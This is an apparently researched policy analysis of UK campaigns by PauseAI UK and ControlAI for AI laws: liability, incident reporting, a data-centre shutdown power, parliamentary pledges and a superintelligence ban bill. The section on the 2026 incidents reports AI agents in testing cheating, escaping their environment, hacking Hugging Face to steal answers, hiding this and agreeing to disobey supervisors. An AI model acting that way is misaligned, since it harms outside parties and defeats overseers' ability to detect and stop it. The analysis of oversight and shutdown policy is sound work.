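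PauseAI UK wants the British government to make AI companies legally responsible when their models enable severe harm, such as a cyberattack on national infrastructure. It invited volunteers to Parliament on 23 June 2026 to press their MPs for such a law. Miller considers this the most useful legislation that Britain could realistically pass soon.

The campaign asks the government to bring in the law, and whoever drafts it will have to decide what "enable" means. PauseAI UK cites a case from February 2026 in which one person used commercially available AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies and take the data of 195 million citizens. A bill would have to settle whether the AI company was liable if the hacker had tricked the model into helping, or if the model had only saved the hacker time. The threat of being sued might make companies more careful, but, like existing liability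 law, it offers little protection against the disasters PauseAI fears most, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

| Request | Form | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's global treaty | Policy outline | Published on its website |
| PauseAI US's pause and treaty | Policy aim | Meetings with members of Congress |
| PauseAI UK's liability law | Policy aim | Lobbying of MPs |
| PauseAI UK's flag for machine learning in incident reports | Amendment text | Withdrawn in committee, February 2026 |
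| PauseAI UK's duty to send incident data to the AI Security Institute | Amendment text | Debated in the Commons without a vote, June 2026 |
| PauseAI UK's duty to keep shutdown and backup systems | Amendment text | Sent to the committee as evidence, January 2026 |
| Sobel and ControlAI's power to shut data centres | New clause | Debated in the Commons without a vote, June 2026 |

### The letter to Google DeepMind

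PauseAI UK made its best-known small request in an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, rather than through legislation. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other companies had made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises to assess the risks of their most advanced models and to be open about how they did it. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety testing. PauseAI UK then wrote the letter, and its members emailed their MPs asking them to sign it.

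Sixty-three politicians from several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, signed the letter, which came out on 29 August 2025. They accused the company of breaking its promises, called the release "a dangerous precedent" and asked Google to clarify its commitment. Only two MPs and one peer came when the group showed a documentary in Parliament that October about a Californian AI bill.

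TIME magazine, which broke the story, established that Google DeepMind had not given the AI Security Institute (AISI) access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave AISI early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. Miller points out the timing, but the company may have changed its practice for other reasons.

The political effects are easier to trace. Several signatories spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK proposed and helped to organise in December. The group drafted some of the speeches, and Miller believes three MPs, Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam, used its notes. Mohamed later tabled the group's amendments. In its evidence on the cyber security bill, PauseAI UK also used the Gemini case to argue that AISI could not rely on companies to volunteer information.

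### One incident, with and without the flag

PauseAI UK (2026) sent that evidence to the bill's committee in January. It was concerned that machine-learning systems can fail in ways nobody designed or expected, while the bill measures an incident only by its effects.

Suppose a water company lets such a system control its pumps. One night, the system shuts down a pumping station because an unusual mix of sensor readings resembles a fault in its training data. Two hundred homes briefly lose pressure, and an engineer restarts the pumps by hand after fifteen minutes. Nine other water companies use the same system.

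Under the government's bill, the company would consider how badly the incident disrupted its service, how many users it affected, how long it lasted and how large an area it covered. All four are small, so the company would not have to report the incident, and the other nine companies might never hear of the fault.

If the pumps had stayed off for two days, the company would have had to notify its regulator within 24 hours and send a full report within 72. The government's cyber response team, the CSIRT, would have received a copy. But no rule would have required the company to identify the machine-learning system, or the CSIRT to tell AISI.

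PauseAI UK's amendments would also require the company to consider "whether the incident involves failure modes not previously observed in the relevant sector" that materially involved an autonomous or adaptive machine-learning system. This would apply even if someone prevented or limited the damage, so the fifteen-minute failure should count. The company's report would have to include "details of those systems and their involvement in the incident". The CSIRT would then have 72 hours to send the technical information to AISI, which could look for similar failures and warn the other nine companies.

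The wording would not reliably produce that result. The bill's test is whether an incident's impact was significant, and PauseAI UK adds a factor about the incident's cause. The water company could argue that a failure an engineer fixed in fifteen minutes had no significant impact, even if it was a new kind of failure. The word "previously" causes another problem, because if a second water company had the same brief failure a month later, the failure would no longer be new to the sector and that company might not have to report it. AISI would then miss the repetition it was supposed to detect. The amendments also require the CSIRT to inform AISI, but don't require AISI to warn anyone.

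Mohamed tabled these amendments almost word for word. Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow minister, moved the first on 5 February without having discussed them with Mohamed, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). He spoke mainly about hackers using AI, so the committee heard little about systems that fail without an attacker. Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that singling out AI would give undue priority to one source of risk. Spencer withdrew the amendment.

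Narayan's answer is a reasonable objection to the extra factor, because a failure in ordinary software can be just as dangerous. It is a weaker objection to sharing the reports, since sending a machine learning report to the government's machine learning experts doesn't give it priority over anything else.

Only the sharing duty returned in June. Amendment 6 would have made the CSIRT pass on information about any incident it considered to materially involve machine learning, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). This avoided most of Narayan's objection but lost much of the benefit, because AISI would still never hear about the fifteen-minute failure and would hear about the two-day one only if the CSIRT worked out that machine learning was involved. The company would have no specific duty to mention that.

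### A power to shut down data centres

Alex Sobel's amendment, new clause 12, would allow regulations to give a minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that it runs, in an emergency. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* credits ControlAI with spearheading the amendment in March 2026.

The full text, in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), lets the minister act only with reasonable grounds to believe three things:

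1. Something has compromised the security or operation of an important computer system.
2. An AI system that a data centre uses or deploys caused this or contributed to it.
3. The result is a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The AI doesn't have to be superintelligent or act on its own. The clause describes superintelligence only in a list of subjects that ministers must report on every six months, so the description doesn't limit the shutdown power. If a hacker used an ordinary chatbot in a London data centre to cut off a region's electricity, the minister could have the chatbot turned off.

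The clause works less well for the danger that most worries ControlAI. An AI system counts as "used or deployed" only if a substantial number of people in Britain, or the operators of essential services, have access to it. If a laboratory's staff feared that an unreleased model was trying to escape, the power would not apply, because the public can't use the model and it hasn't yet compromised anything. An emergency direction under ControlAI's own bill could cover that case. The clause also can't stop a model that runs abroad, as most leading models do.

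The government's bill already lets a minister order a regulated company to disable equipment when a security compromise threatens national security. PauseAI UK objects that the bill doesn't ensure that a means of disabling the equipment exists. It also fears that the duty to consult the company first would take too long. The second complaint is weaker, since the minister has to consult only as far as is reasonably practicable, which may mean little consultation in an emergency.

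Sobel's clause would mainly add requirements to prepare for a shutdown. Regulations would have to make data centres install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, the data centre would have to report what happened and take steps to prevent a repeat before it reopened.

The clause does not prepare the people who depend on the data centre for a shutdown. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, including some in hospitals and airlines. A minister who feared a similar result might hesitate to order a shutdown. PauseAI UK's proposed duty would help by requiring essential services to be able to disable any machine-learning system they relied on, keep a basic service running without it, and test both abilities regularly. PauseAI UK considers this gap the most important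 one in the bill, and its text would complement Sobel's well.

Parts of Sobel's clause also need more work. Under it, regulations "may" create the shutdown power, so a minister who disliked the idea could choose not to create it. Neglecting the preparations would be an offence, but ignoring a shutdown order might not be, and the clause sets no penalty. In the debate on 16 June, recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the Labour MP Melanie Ward said that any operator who received an order would have an immediate right to a High Court review. The clause gives that right only when officials step in because they suspect an offence, so an operator who obeyed an order would have less protection than one whom officials had to force to comply.

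Eleven MPs co-sponsored the clause: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, and Mohamed, an independent. Ward and another Labour MP, Luke Myer, supported it in the debate. Ward argued that the equipment would cost very little compared with a major cyberattack, and that Parliament had waited too long to regulate social media. Two weeks earlier, Sobel had named two kinds of national emergency that Britain must prepare for, AI and data centres, and climate and nature, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026).

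The Commons never voted on Sobel's clause or on amendment 6. MPs rejected the three other changes they voted on, the closest by 162 votes to 246, and then passed the bill at third reading without a vote, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). With a government majority that large, Sobel's clause could have passed only if ministers had accepted it or many Labour MPs had rebelled. Sobel voted with the government against one of the other changes.

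An amendment that fails in the Commons can return in the Lords. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that the Liberal Democrats asked MPs to add the risk of fraud to the bill, and that Baroness Ludford later tabled the same words in the Lords. A peer could also table either AI amendment again.

### Do small requests get in the way of a ban?

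A small measure can displace a larger one if ministers use it as proof that they have already acted. Narayan came close to this in committee, when he mentioned AISI's work while asking MPs not to press the flag. If Parliament had passed Sobel's clause, a future minister could have cited the shutdown power as a reason not to restrict what companies build, even though that power would not stop a company from training a superintelligence. Working on the wording of an incident report also leaves campaigners and friendly MPs less time to argue for a treaty.

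Sobel's record suggests that the two can go together. He called for a ban in December 2025, tabled the shutdown clause the following spring and then introduced ControlAI's bill. The amendment also gave Ward a reason to warn the Commons about superintelligence during a debate on cyber security. PauseAI UK's relationship with Mohamed also grew, from speech notes to amendments to advice on his questions in Parliament. These are only a few MPs, and most were probably sympathetic already, but there is no sign that the smaller request made any of them less willing to support a larger one.

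The better argument for small measures is that some preparations take too long to leave until an emergency. Officials need a collection of past reports to recognise a pattern of failures, and data centre operators need time to install and test shutdown equipment. A treaty would need much of the same groundwork. Britain could comply sooner with an agreement like MIRI's if it already had secure lines to its data centres and staff who had practised turning them off.

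This argument strongly supports PauseAI UK's shutdown and backup duty, the incident reports and the preparations in Sobel's clause. It gives little support to the liability law, which creates no emergency power and produces information mainly through lawsuits after the damage. The case for that law depends on whether it would make companies more careful.

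## Collecting pledges from parliamentarians

Many more MPs will sign a statement with no legal force than will sponsor a clause that gives ministers new powers. ControlAI has collected such signatures since late 2024 and presents them as evidence that politicians take superintelligence seriously. Alex Sobel signed and later introduced the group's bill.

### From cold email to signature

ControlAI's staff email politicians they have never met, offer a briefing and ask them to sign a pledge. They then ask signatories to speak publicly and to act in Parliament. According to Andrea Miotti, the group began by contacting every lawmaker in the UK. Counting members of the legislatures in Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast, that is about 1,700 people.

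The adviser García Martínez gave a large share of the early briefings. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes meetings with more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were peers, and the rest came from the devolved legislatures. Two members of the team usually led each meeting. García Martínez had doubled the number of meetings by the time of a later post, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

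ControlAI also gives the public a tool for writing to their representatives. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain, and the British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* attributes only five to ten signatures to these emails. Some of the emails may also have made an MP more willing to accept a briefing.

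The number of signatories passed 100 in December 2025 and reached 125 by 5 May 2026, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. In August 2026 the total on ControlAI's website, *Superintelligent AI*, was still "over 125". ControlAI gained about eight names a month in the first year, five a month the following spring, and apparently very few over the summer, probably because the most willing politicians had already signed.

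In mid-May ControlAI's published list named 120 different people, five fewer than the total. They were 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of devolved legislatures. (The Labour MP Kim Johnson appeared twice.) The five missing people must be MPs or peers, and the group may not have added them yet.

The 125 signatures followed more than 160 briefings. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when their meeting began went on to sign. This rate leaves out anyone who signed by email without a meeting. At this rate, 160 meetings, each with a different politician who had not yet signed, would have produced about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so signatories must have joined in some other way, perhaps after reading the first email. Dividing signatures by briefings gives 78%, which overstates the success rate of the meetings.

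Even the 48.5% figure doesn't measure how persuasive the briefing would be to an average politician. About nine in ten of the people ControlAI could have briefed never had a meeting, and those who accepted one were probably already more interested.

### Who signed

The May total amounts to about 7% of MPs, 6% of peers and 11% of devolved members. ControlAI correctly calls its support cross-party, but the parties are very unevenly represented among the 44 MPs on the published list.

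| Party | MPs on the list | Seats won in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 411 | 6% |
| Conservative | 3 | 121 | 2% |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 72 | 1% |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| Green | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Reform UK | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| Alliance and SDLP (Northern Ireland) | 2 | 3 | 67% |

A third of the MPs who have signed come from small parties, which hold very few seats. In the three largest parties, fewer than one MP in twenty has signed. The Conservatives are much better represented in the Lords, where about seventeen of their peers have signed. Peers can start debates and amend bills, but they can't introduce a bill in the Commons and don't answer to voters.

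The list appears to include no member of the British government. Ministers have to defend government policy, so they could hardly sign a statement pressing for a new law. Naomi Long, Northern Ireland's justice minister, has signed, but her department does not regulate AI. Many other signatories are former ministers, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, the former culture secretary John Whittingdale and Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister.

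A list of signatories also goes out of date as lawmakers leave office. Scotland and Wales held elections on 7 May 2026, two days after the count of 125, and 25 of the 32 devolved signatories sat in those two parliaments. ControlAI's total had not fallen by August, so it may include people who are no longer lawmakers. The Conservative Environment Network, a group of Conservative MPs who support green policies, shrank from more than 130 members to 49 after the 2024 general election.

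### What the statements ask for

The British statement has three short paragraphs. In the first, the signatories note that Nobel laureates, scientists and heads of AI companies have called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. This is true, and a politician can endorse it without agreeing with the call. In the second, the signatories praise specialised AI and add that "superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security". In the third, they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

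The security sentence is the only strong claim that signatories make in their own name. The statement never asks for a ban, though that sentence sounds like the start of an argument for one, and the licensing scheme that ControlAI proposed in 2025 would have satisfied the statement. The promise it mentions comes from Labour's 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is asking the government to do something the MP had already promised voters.

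The Canadian statement, online by early June 2026, goes much further. In it, ControlAI says that Canada should negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which it defines in the same words as in its description of the British shutdown amendment. This is close to the aim of MIRI's treaty, since a verified ban requires inspectors. In one respect, the statement is easier to support than ControlAI's British bill, because it calls for negotiation by the government and would not by itself restrict any Canadian company.

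The page had thirteen entries in June, nine from MPs and four from senators. The MPs include three former cabinet ministers (Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault) and several Conservatives. Martin Champoux signed "on behalf of the MPs of Bloc Québécois", a party with about twenty seats. In August ControlAI claimed more than 30 Canadian supporters, which is roughly the total if every Bloc MP is added to the twelve other names. If ControlAI counted this way, many of the supporters have not signed individually.

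One employee had met about 100 Canadian lawmakers by May, and about one in eight of them had signed by June, compared with nearly half of those briefed in Britain. The Canadian statement's stronger wording probably explains part of the difference, but the statement was also much newer. The meetings also led to a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, according to ControlAI's *2025 Impact report*.

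ControlAI had barely started collecting pledges in Germany by April 2026, when it listed one supporter there, the Social Democrat Matthias Mieves. The statement above his name called for protecting Germans but also for Canada to negotiate the treaty, and the page invited members of the House of Lords to sign. Mieves presumably meant to support a German version of the Canadian text.

### How the campaign compares with others

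In May 2026, lgonza and a co-author published an evaluation of ControlAI's British campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good. They compared it with eight other campaigns that had sought support from politicians or voters. They estimated how many names each campaign collected, how long this took and how many staff worked on it.

They also looked for advantages each campaign started with, such as founders with political contacts or an issue the public already cared about. They found none for ControlAI and at least one for each of the others. They concluded that ControlAI had recruited parliamentarians about as fast as any of the other campaigns, with fewer people, and that giving it more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

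Six of the eight campaigns sought support from national politicians. The last two columns below follow from the evaluators' figures.

| Campaign | Names | Time | Staff working on Parliament | Names a year | Names a year per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 3 | 94 | 31 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 45 | 22–45 |
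| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 118 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2 | 17 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 9 | 2–3 |
| Results UK, on international development | 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | 9 | 1–2 |

The other two campaigns are less comparable because Greenpeace collected promises from voters and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up local councillors, 1,152 of them in two months.

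The evaluators write that ControlAI gained more names per staff member than Zero Hour. By their own figures, this is true if Zero Hour had two people working on Parliament, but not if it had one. They also count the period from December 2024 as sixteen months, although it is seventeen. Counting from November 2024, when ControlAI says it gave its first briefings, would lower its rate to about 83 names a year.

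Counting only MPs changes the comparison with the People's Pledge more. The 87 parliamentarians it recruited were all MPs, whereas ControlAI had recruited 46 or 47 MPs by May 2026, or about 33 a year. The People's Pledge therefore recruited MPs more than twice as fast. But it had much more help. A wealthy Labour donor chaired it, Boris Johnson signed within ten days, and 61% of the public already wanted a referendum.

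The evaluators say that ControlAI reached 8.9% of all parliamentarians. They seem to have divided all 125 signatories by the membership of the two Houses at Westminster, although 32 of them sit elsewhere. Among Westminster members alone, the share is about 6.6%. The correction matters little for the main conclusion, but it removes ControlAI's lead over the Palestine Solidarity Campaign, which reached 6.8% of councillors.

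Comparing what each campaign asked for is harder. The evaluators rate ControlAI's request as "high", meaning it takes real commitment, and as the first of its kind. Those ratings are fair for the sentence about national security but generous for the demand for binding regulation, which was already government policy. Politicians who supported Zero Hour, by contrast, backed a particular bill.

The authors disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and was founded with help from some ControlAI staff, and that ControlAI commented on a draft. They compared ControlAI with campaigns that had done relatively well, so they did not hold it to a low standard. They admit they can't tell how many signatories would have reached the same view without a briefing, or whether another group could repeat the method. Their case for more funding is weaker than their case about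 speed, because they compare campaigns by staffing and say little about what each cost or changed.

The evaluation also compares ControlAI's access to ministers with the industry's. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with British ministers about AI, while ControlAI had about one. At the technology department, people from industry outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one. The evaluation acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, since ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers and peers. But ministers decide whether a bill gets government time, and they were hearing mostly from the companies.

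### Signatories in the House of Lords

On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative signatory, opened a debate on whether advanced AI would stay controllable. He thanked ControlAI for helping with his speech. He asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it (Hansard, 2026).

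Of the twelve speakers besides the minister, nine are on ControlAI's list, but they wanted different things. Lord Goldsmith also supported a prohibition, and Baroness Cass agreed with almost everything Fairfax had said. Baroness Kidron spoke mostly about Britain's dependence on American technology firms, citing a £240 million defence contract with the data company Palantir. Baroness Foster discussed unregulated AI toys as well as superintelligence. Camrose wanted governments to agree on a definition of artificial general intelligence first.

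Lord Leong replied for the government that most AI should be regulated where people use it. He described the work of the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models. He did not promise legislation, and said he thought it would be very difficult to cover everything in one AI bill.

Three weeks later, Lord Hunt, a Labour signatory who also thanked ControlAI, asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence. This more demanding question divided the speakers more clearly. Hansard (2026) lists ten speakers besides the minister. The four on ControlAI's list all supported a halt or a prohibition. Of the other six, only Lord Strasburger did, calling a moratorium and binding international rules "our only hope".

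Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible to negotiate while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, after talking with colleagues at the AI Security Institute, judged it unenforceable and preferred both a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and legal powers to test models. Lord Markham feared that if democracies stopped developing superintelligence, North Korea or a terrorist group might build it first. Hunt had already answered part of this by pointing out that rival governments had agreed to limit nuclear and chemical weapons, but Markham replied that superintelligence would be much easier to hide than a nuclear programme.

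The pledge may not be the reason the four signatories were united. The list gives no dates, so some of them may have signed after they spoke, and people who already wanted a halt were more likely to sign.

On 3 February Baroness Berger, another Labour signatory, asked ministers when they expected superintelligence to arrive. She then asked when the government would regulate AI, and argued for independent testing before and after release. Three other signatories asked about a human rights convention, jobs and a Californian transparency law (Hansard, 2026). Nobody asked for a ban. Leong said the government would legislate where necessary, but carefully.

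By July, Berger was leading ControlAI's parliamentary campaign. She told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, that success would mean formal recognition of AI as such a threat, guardrails, and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities. That investment has little to do with stopping superintelligence, and a minister who wanted Britain to compete harder in AI could support it.

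Supporters sometimes cite the number of signatures as if everyone had signed a stronger statement. In the second debate, Lord Clement-Jones said that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign, then listed the campaign's proposals, including a ban and a licensing system. The statement the parliamentarians signed mentions neither a ban nor licensing. Sobel was more careful in LabourList, where he wrote that more than 100 colleagues had joined him in supporting the statement and quoted its request for binding regulation.

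### The letter to Andy Burnham

The letter of 11 September 2026 is a better measure of support for a ban. Stan (2026) reports in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support Sobel's bill, which Sobel had introduced three days earlier. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement.

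| Text | Supporters | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| British pledge | 125 in May 2026 | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI |
| Canadian pledge | 13 entries in June 2026 | A verified international ban |
| German pledge | 1 in April 2026 | Apparently the same |
| Letter to Burnham | More than 70 in September 2026 | Government support for the bill, and an international agreement |

Stan names five signatories besides Sobel. Four were on the pledge list in May: former civil service head Robin Butler, John McDonnell, Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster. The fifth, the broadcaster and peer Floella Benjamin, was not. A reporter would naturally pick out well-known people like these, so the overlap among the other signatories could be quite different.

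The letter would be an advance on the pledge however many people signed both. If almost everyone who signed the letter had also signed the pledge, about three-quarters of the pledge's Westminster signatories had moved from asking for regulation to supporting a ban. If the overlap was much smaller, ControlAI had found dozens of new supporters at Westminster for a far stronger demand. The letter has fewer names than the pledge partly because members of the devolved legislatures, who made up a quarter of the pledge's supporters, did not take part.

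Events may have helped as much as ControlAI's persuasion. In July an AI agent that OpenAI was testing had escaped from its test area and attacked another company, so by September the signatories could cite a real incident. The letter also came just after the bill, which gave them a specific text to support.

The government does not support the bill. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that humans must always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). All the letter's signatories would agree with that principle, but so could an AI company that believed it could build a controllable superintelligence.

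### Does a signature cost anything?

Pledges are open to the criticism that politicians sign many statements and forget them. Signing this one takes a short email, commits nobody to vote for anything and supports a policy that the governing party had already promised. Backbenchers lose little by signing and can tell worried constituents that they have acted.

The pledge does show which parliamentarians are willing to be associated with the subject. About half of those who were briefed did not sign, whereas almost all of them would probably have signed out of politeness if doing so had no downside. Some presumably disagreed, and others may have worried about seeming alarmist or annoying their party leaders.

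ControlAI's better defence is that the list helps it find people who will do more. Its pledge page also tells MPs that the group has a full draft bill and "would be honoured" if one of them would introduce it. Sobel introduced it. Fairfax, Hunt and Berger raised the subject in the Lords, and at least three signatories, McDonnell, Desmond Swayne and Ben Lake, co-sponsored the shutdown clause. Browne, who signed the mild British pledge, later argued for a worldwide prohibition and said that all governments should, in principle, be able to agree on one (Browne, 2026).

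Most of these people might have acted anyway, and some allies came from outside the list. Melanie Ward and Luke Myer, who spoke for Sobel's clause, and Iqbal Mohamed, who co-sponsored it, were not on the list in May. Still, a private member's bill needs only one MP to introduce it, and having about 160 conversations is a sensible way to find that MP.

Fewer than 50 MPs have signed the pledge, far too few to pass a bill. It takes 100 to stop an opponent from talking out a private member's bill. In the closest vote on the cyber security bill, the government would still have won by 34 even if all 25 Labour signatories had switched sides.

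## Getting a bill introduced after the AI incidents of 2026

Campaigners write laws in advance so that politicians have something to adopt in a crisis, and the events of summer 2026 partly tested this plan. AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, other incidents followed, and staff at AI laboratories publicly warned that the technology could kill everyone. ControlAI already had a full bill online, and MIRI had a draft treaty. By the end of September, a British MP and two American lawmakers had launched bills to ban superintelligence, and another American lawmaker was preparing a related bill. No government has backed any of these bills, but the British government has since taken some steps of its own.

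### What the sponsors were reacting to

OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, in an environment it believed was closed. The agents looked for ways to cheat, reached the open internet and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to PoliticsHome. More than a thousand agents took part, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that they tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors.

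OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to a press release from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The release quotes a few of the tens of thousands of messages the agents sent each other, including "We should obey collective". The sponsors picked the most alarming ones, so the quotations are a poor guide to what the agents usually wrote. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to seize power. The delay is more worrying, because nobody can shut down a system they don't know has escaped.

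The same release states that Anthropic and Meta had also acknowledged cases of their AI hacking into other companies. Breese describes how, in September and early October, news organisations reported attacks by American companies' AI agents on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. The sponsors also mention that people had used AI to create new viruses, and conclude that AI could help make weapons that kill tens of millions. The viruses are their weakest example, since a new virus need not be dangerous to people.

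Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI companies were failing to act responsibly. He warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Breese credits Coxon's resignation with making the word "superintelligence" familiar to the public.

### Sobel takes up ControlAI's bill

Very little of the British bill was a response to the Hugging Face attack. Alex Sobel had called for a ban the previous December and had tabled his data centre clause in the spring, and ControlAI's draft was online by 22 May. The group still needed an MP to introduce it. In an article for PoliticsHome, online by 28 July, Sobel announced that he would. He used the attack as his main example and called it "an early warning shot". He also quoted Geoffrey Irving, until recently the chief scientist of the AI Security Institute (AISI), who had said that the best plan was not to build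 superintelligent AI yet.

Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule on Tuesday 8 September. It followed Treasury questions, an urgent question about the Falkland Islands, and ministers' statements on Israel and Palestine and on online safety, according to UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026). The Health Bill came next.

According to Pinsent Masons, Sobel told MPs that a superintelligence built in Britain would be like "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and that the country needed to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. He was presenting the ban as a matter of sovereignty and defence, which might appeal to MPs who dislike regulating businesses.

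The government rejected the bill before he spoke. According to Figueiredo, it told reporters that a ban was not the "right approach", but that it was exploring narrower action on national security risks. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to reconsider.

The letter got more coverage because of the news from the laboratories. IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) put the politicians' request and an Anthropic insider's warning of human extinction in the same headline. The headline also wrongly presented the letter's main request, a ban on building superintelligence, as a power to turn AI off, which ministers could grant while still allowing companies to build superintelligence.

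### The second reading on 13 November

The bill's second reading was due on Friday 13 November, according to Stan. It is unclear what happened that day, but most likely MPs did not debate the bill and it now has a later date.

A date for second reading is easy to get because the MP in charge of the bill names it. Future dates may be provisional, according to the UK Parliament (2026) page for another bill listed for the same Friday. Bills from the annual ballot usually take up most of the debating time. When time runs out, a clerk reads the titles of the remaining bills, and any MP can stop one by calling out "Object", without giving a reason.

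Parallel Parliament's *Friday 11th July 2025* (2025) records several bills being delayed by objections within moments of each other. MPs objected to bills on inflation targets, the rule of law and withdrawal from the European Union, and each got a new date in September. They also objected to Zero Hour's Climate and Nature Bill, and its debate moved to the following May. That campaign had about twice as many supporters as ControlAI's pledge, but a single objection is enough to delay a bill at the end of the queue.

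Sobel's bill could not have become law by early December without the government's help, and there is no sign that ministers have offered any. Unless they do, the bill will lapse when the parliamentary session ends.

### What the British government did instead

Before the attack, ministers had shown little interest in a law on advanced AI. In May an MP asked what they would do about existential risk beyond voluntary commitments. A minister replied that regulations already applied to AI where people use it, and that a new law would let the government regulate more chatbots, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 16 July the government's main legislative plan for AI was a "regulation for growth" bill, according to the same source.

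The policy began to change in October. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that the government added to its list of amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require developers to test their own models, and impose sanctions on those that refused. If a power company or data centre used a model, the model and its developer could come under the law as critical suppliers.

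In February the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had rejected PauseAI UK's amendment to the same bill because he didn't want the bill to single out AI. Eight months later, the government proposed a clause that did single out AI. It added the new powers to the existing bill, so it still avoided the separate AI bill that Narayan had ruled out.

The government's clause has one advantage over ControlAI's draft, which would not apply to a model that a company built entirely in California and then sold in Britain. The clause would give ministers some power over that company as long as an essential service used its product, but it would not forbid the company to build anything. There is no evidence that the government borrowed the clause from ControlAI or PauseAI UK, though both had asked for more testing and information.

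Smith, who opposes the clause, objects that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and mustn't annoy the foreign companies it depends on. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. The European figure suggests that heavier regulation delays or prevents some releases. But the EU has a far broader AI law than Britain and its figure is only four percentage points higher, so a modest duty to allow testing might not make much difference.

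Her complaint about scrutiny is stronger. The government tabled the clause at the last stage where Parliament could make substantial amendments, and Smith expected only one real day of debate. ControlAI's bill has been open to public criticism since May. A law that officials write quickly after an incident is far more likely to pass than one that campaigners publish in advance, but it may get much less scrutiny.

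On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he had spoken that weekend to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and had asked AISI to publish a letter to him about the growing risks. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The government had already set aside another £500 million in the Budget for testing advanced AI and defending against cyberattacks.

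Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds its presidency in 2027. It would have four guardrails:

1. People can control AI systems, notice when one is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

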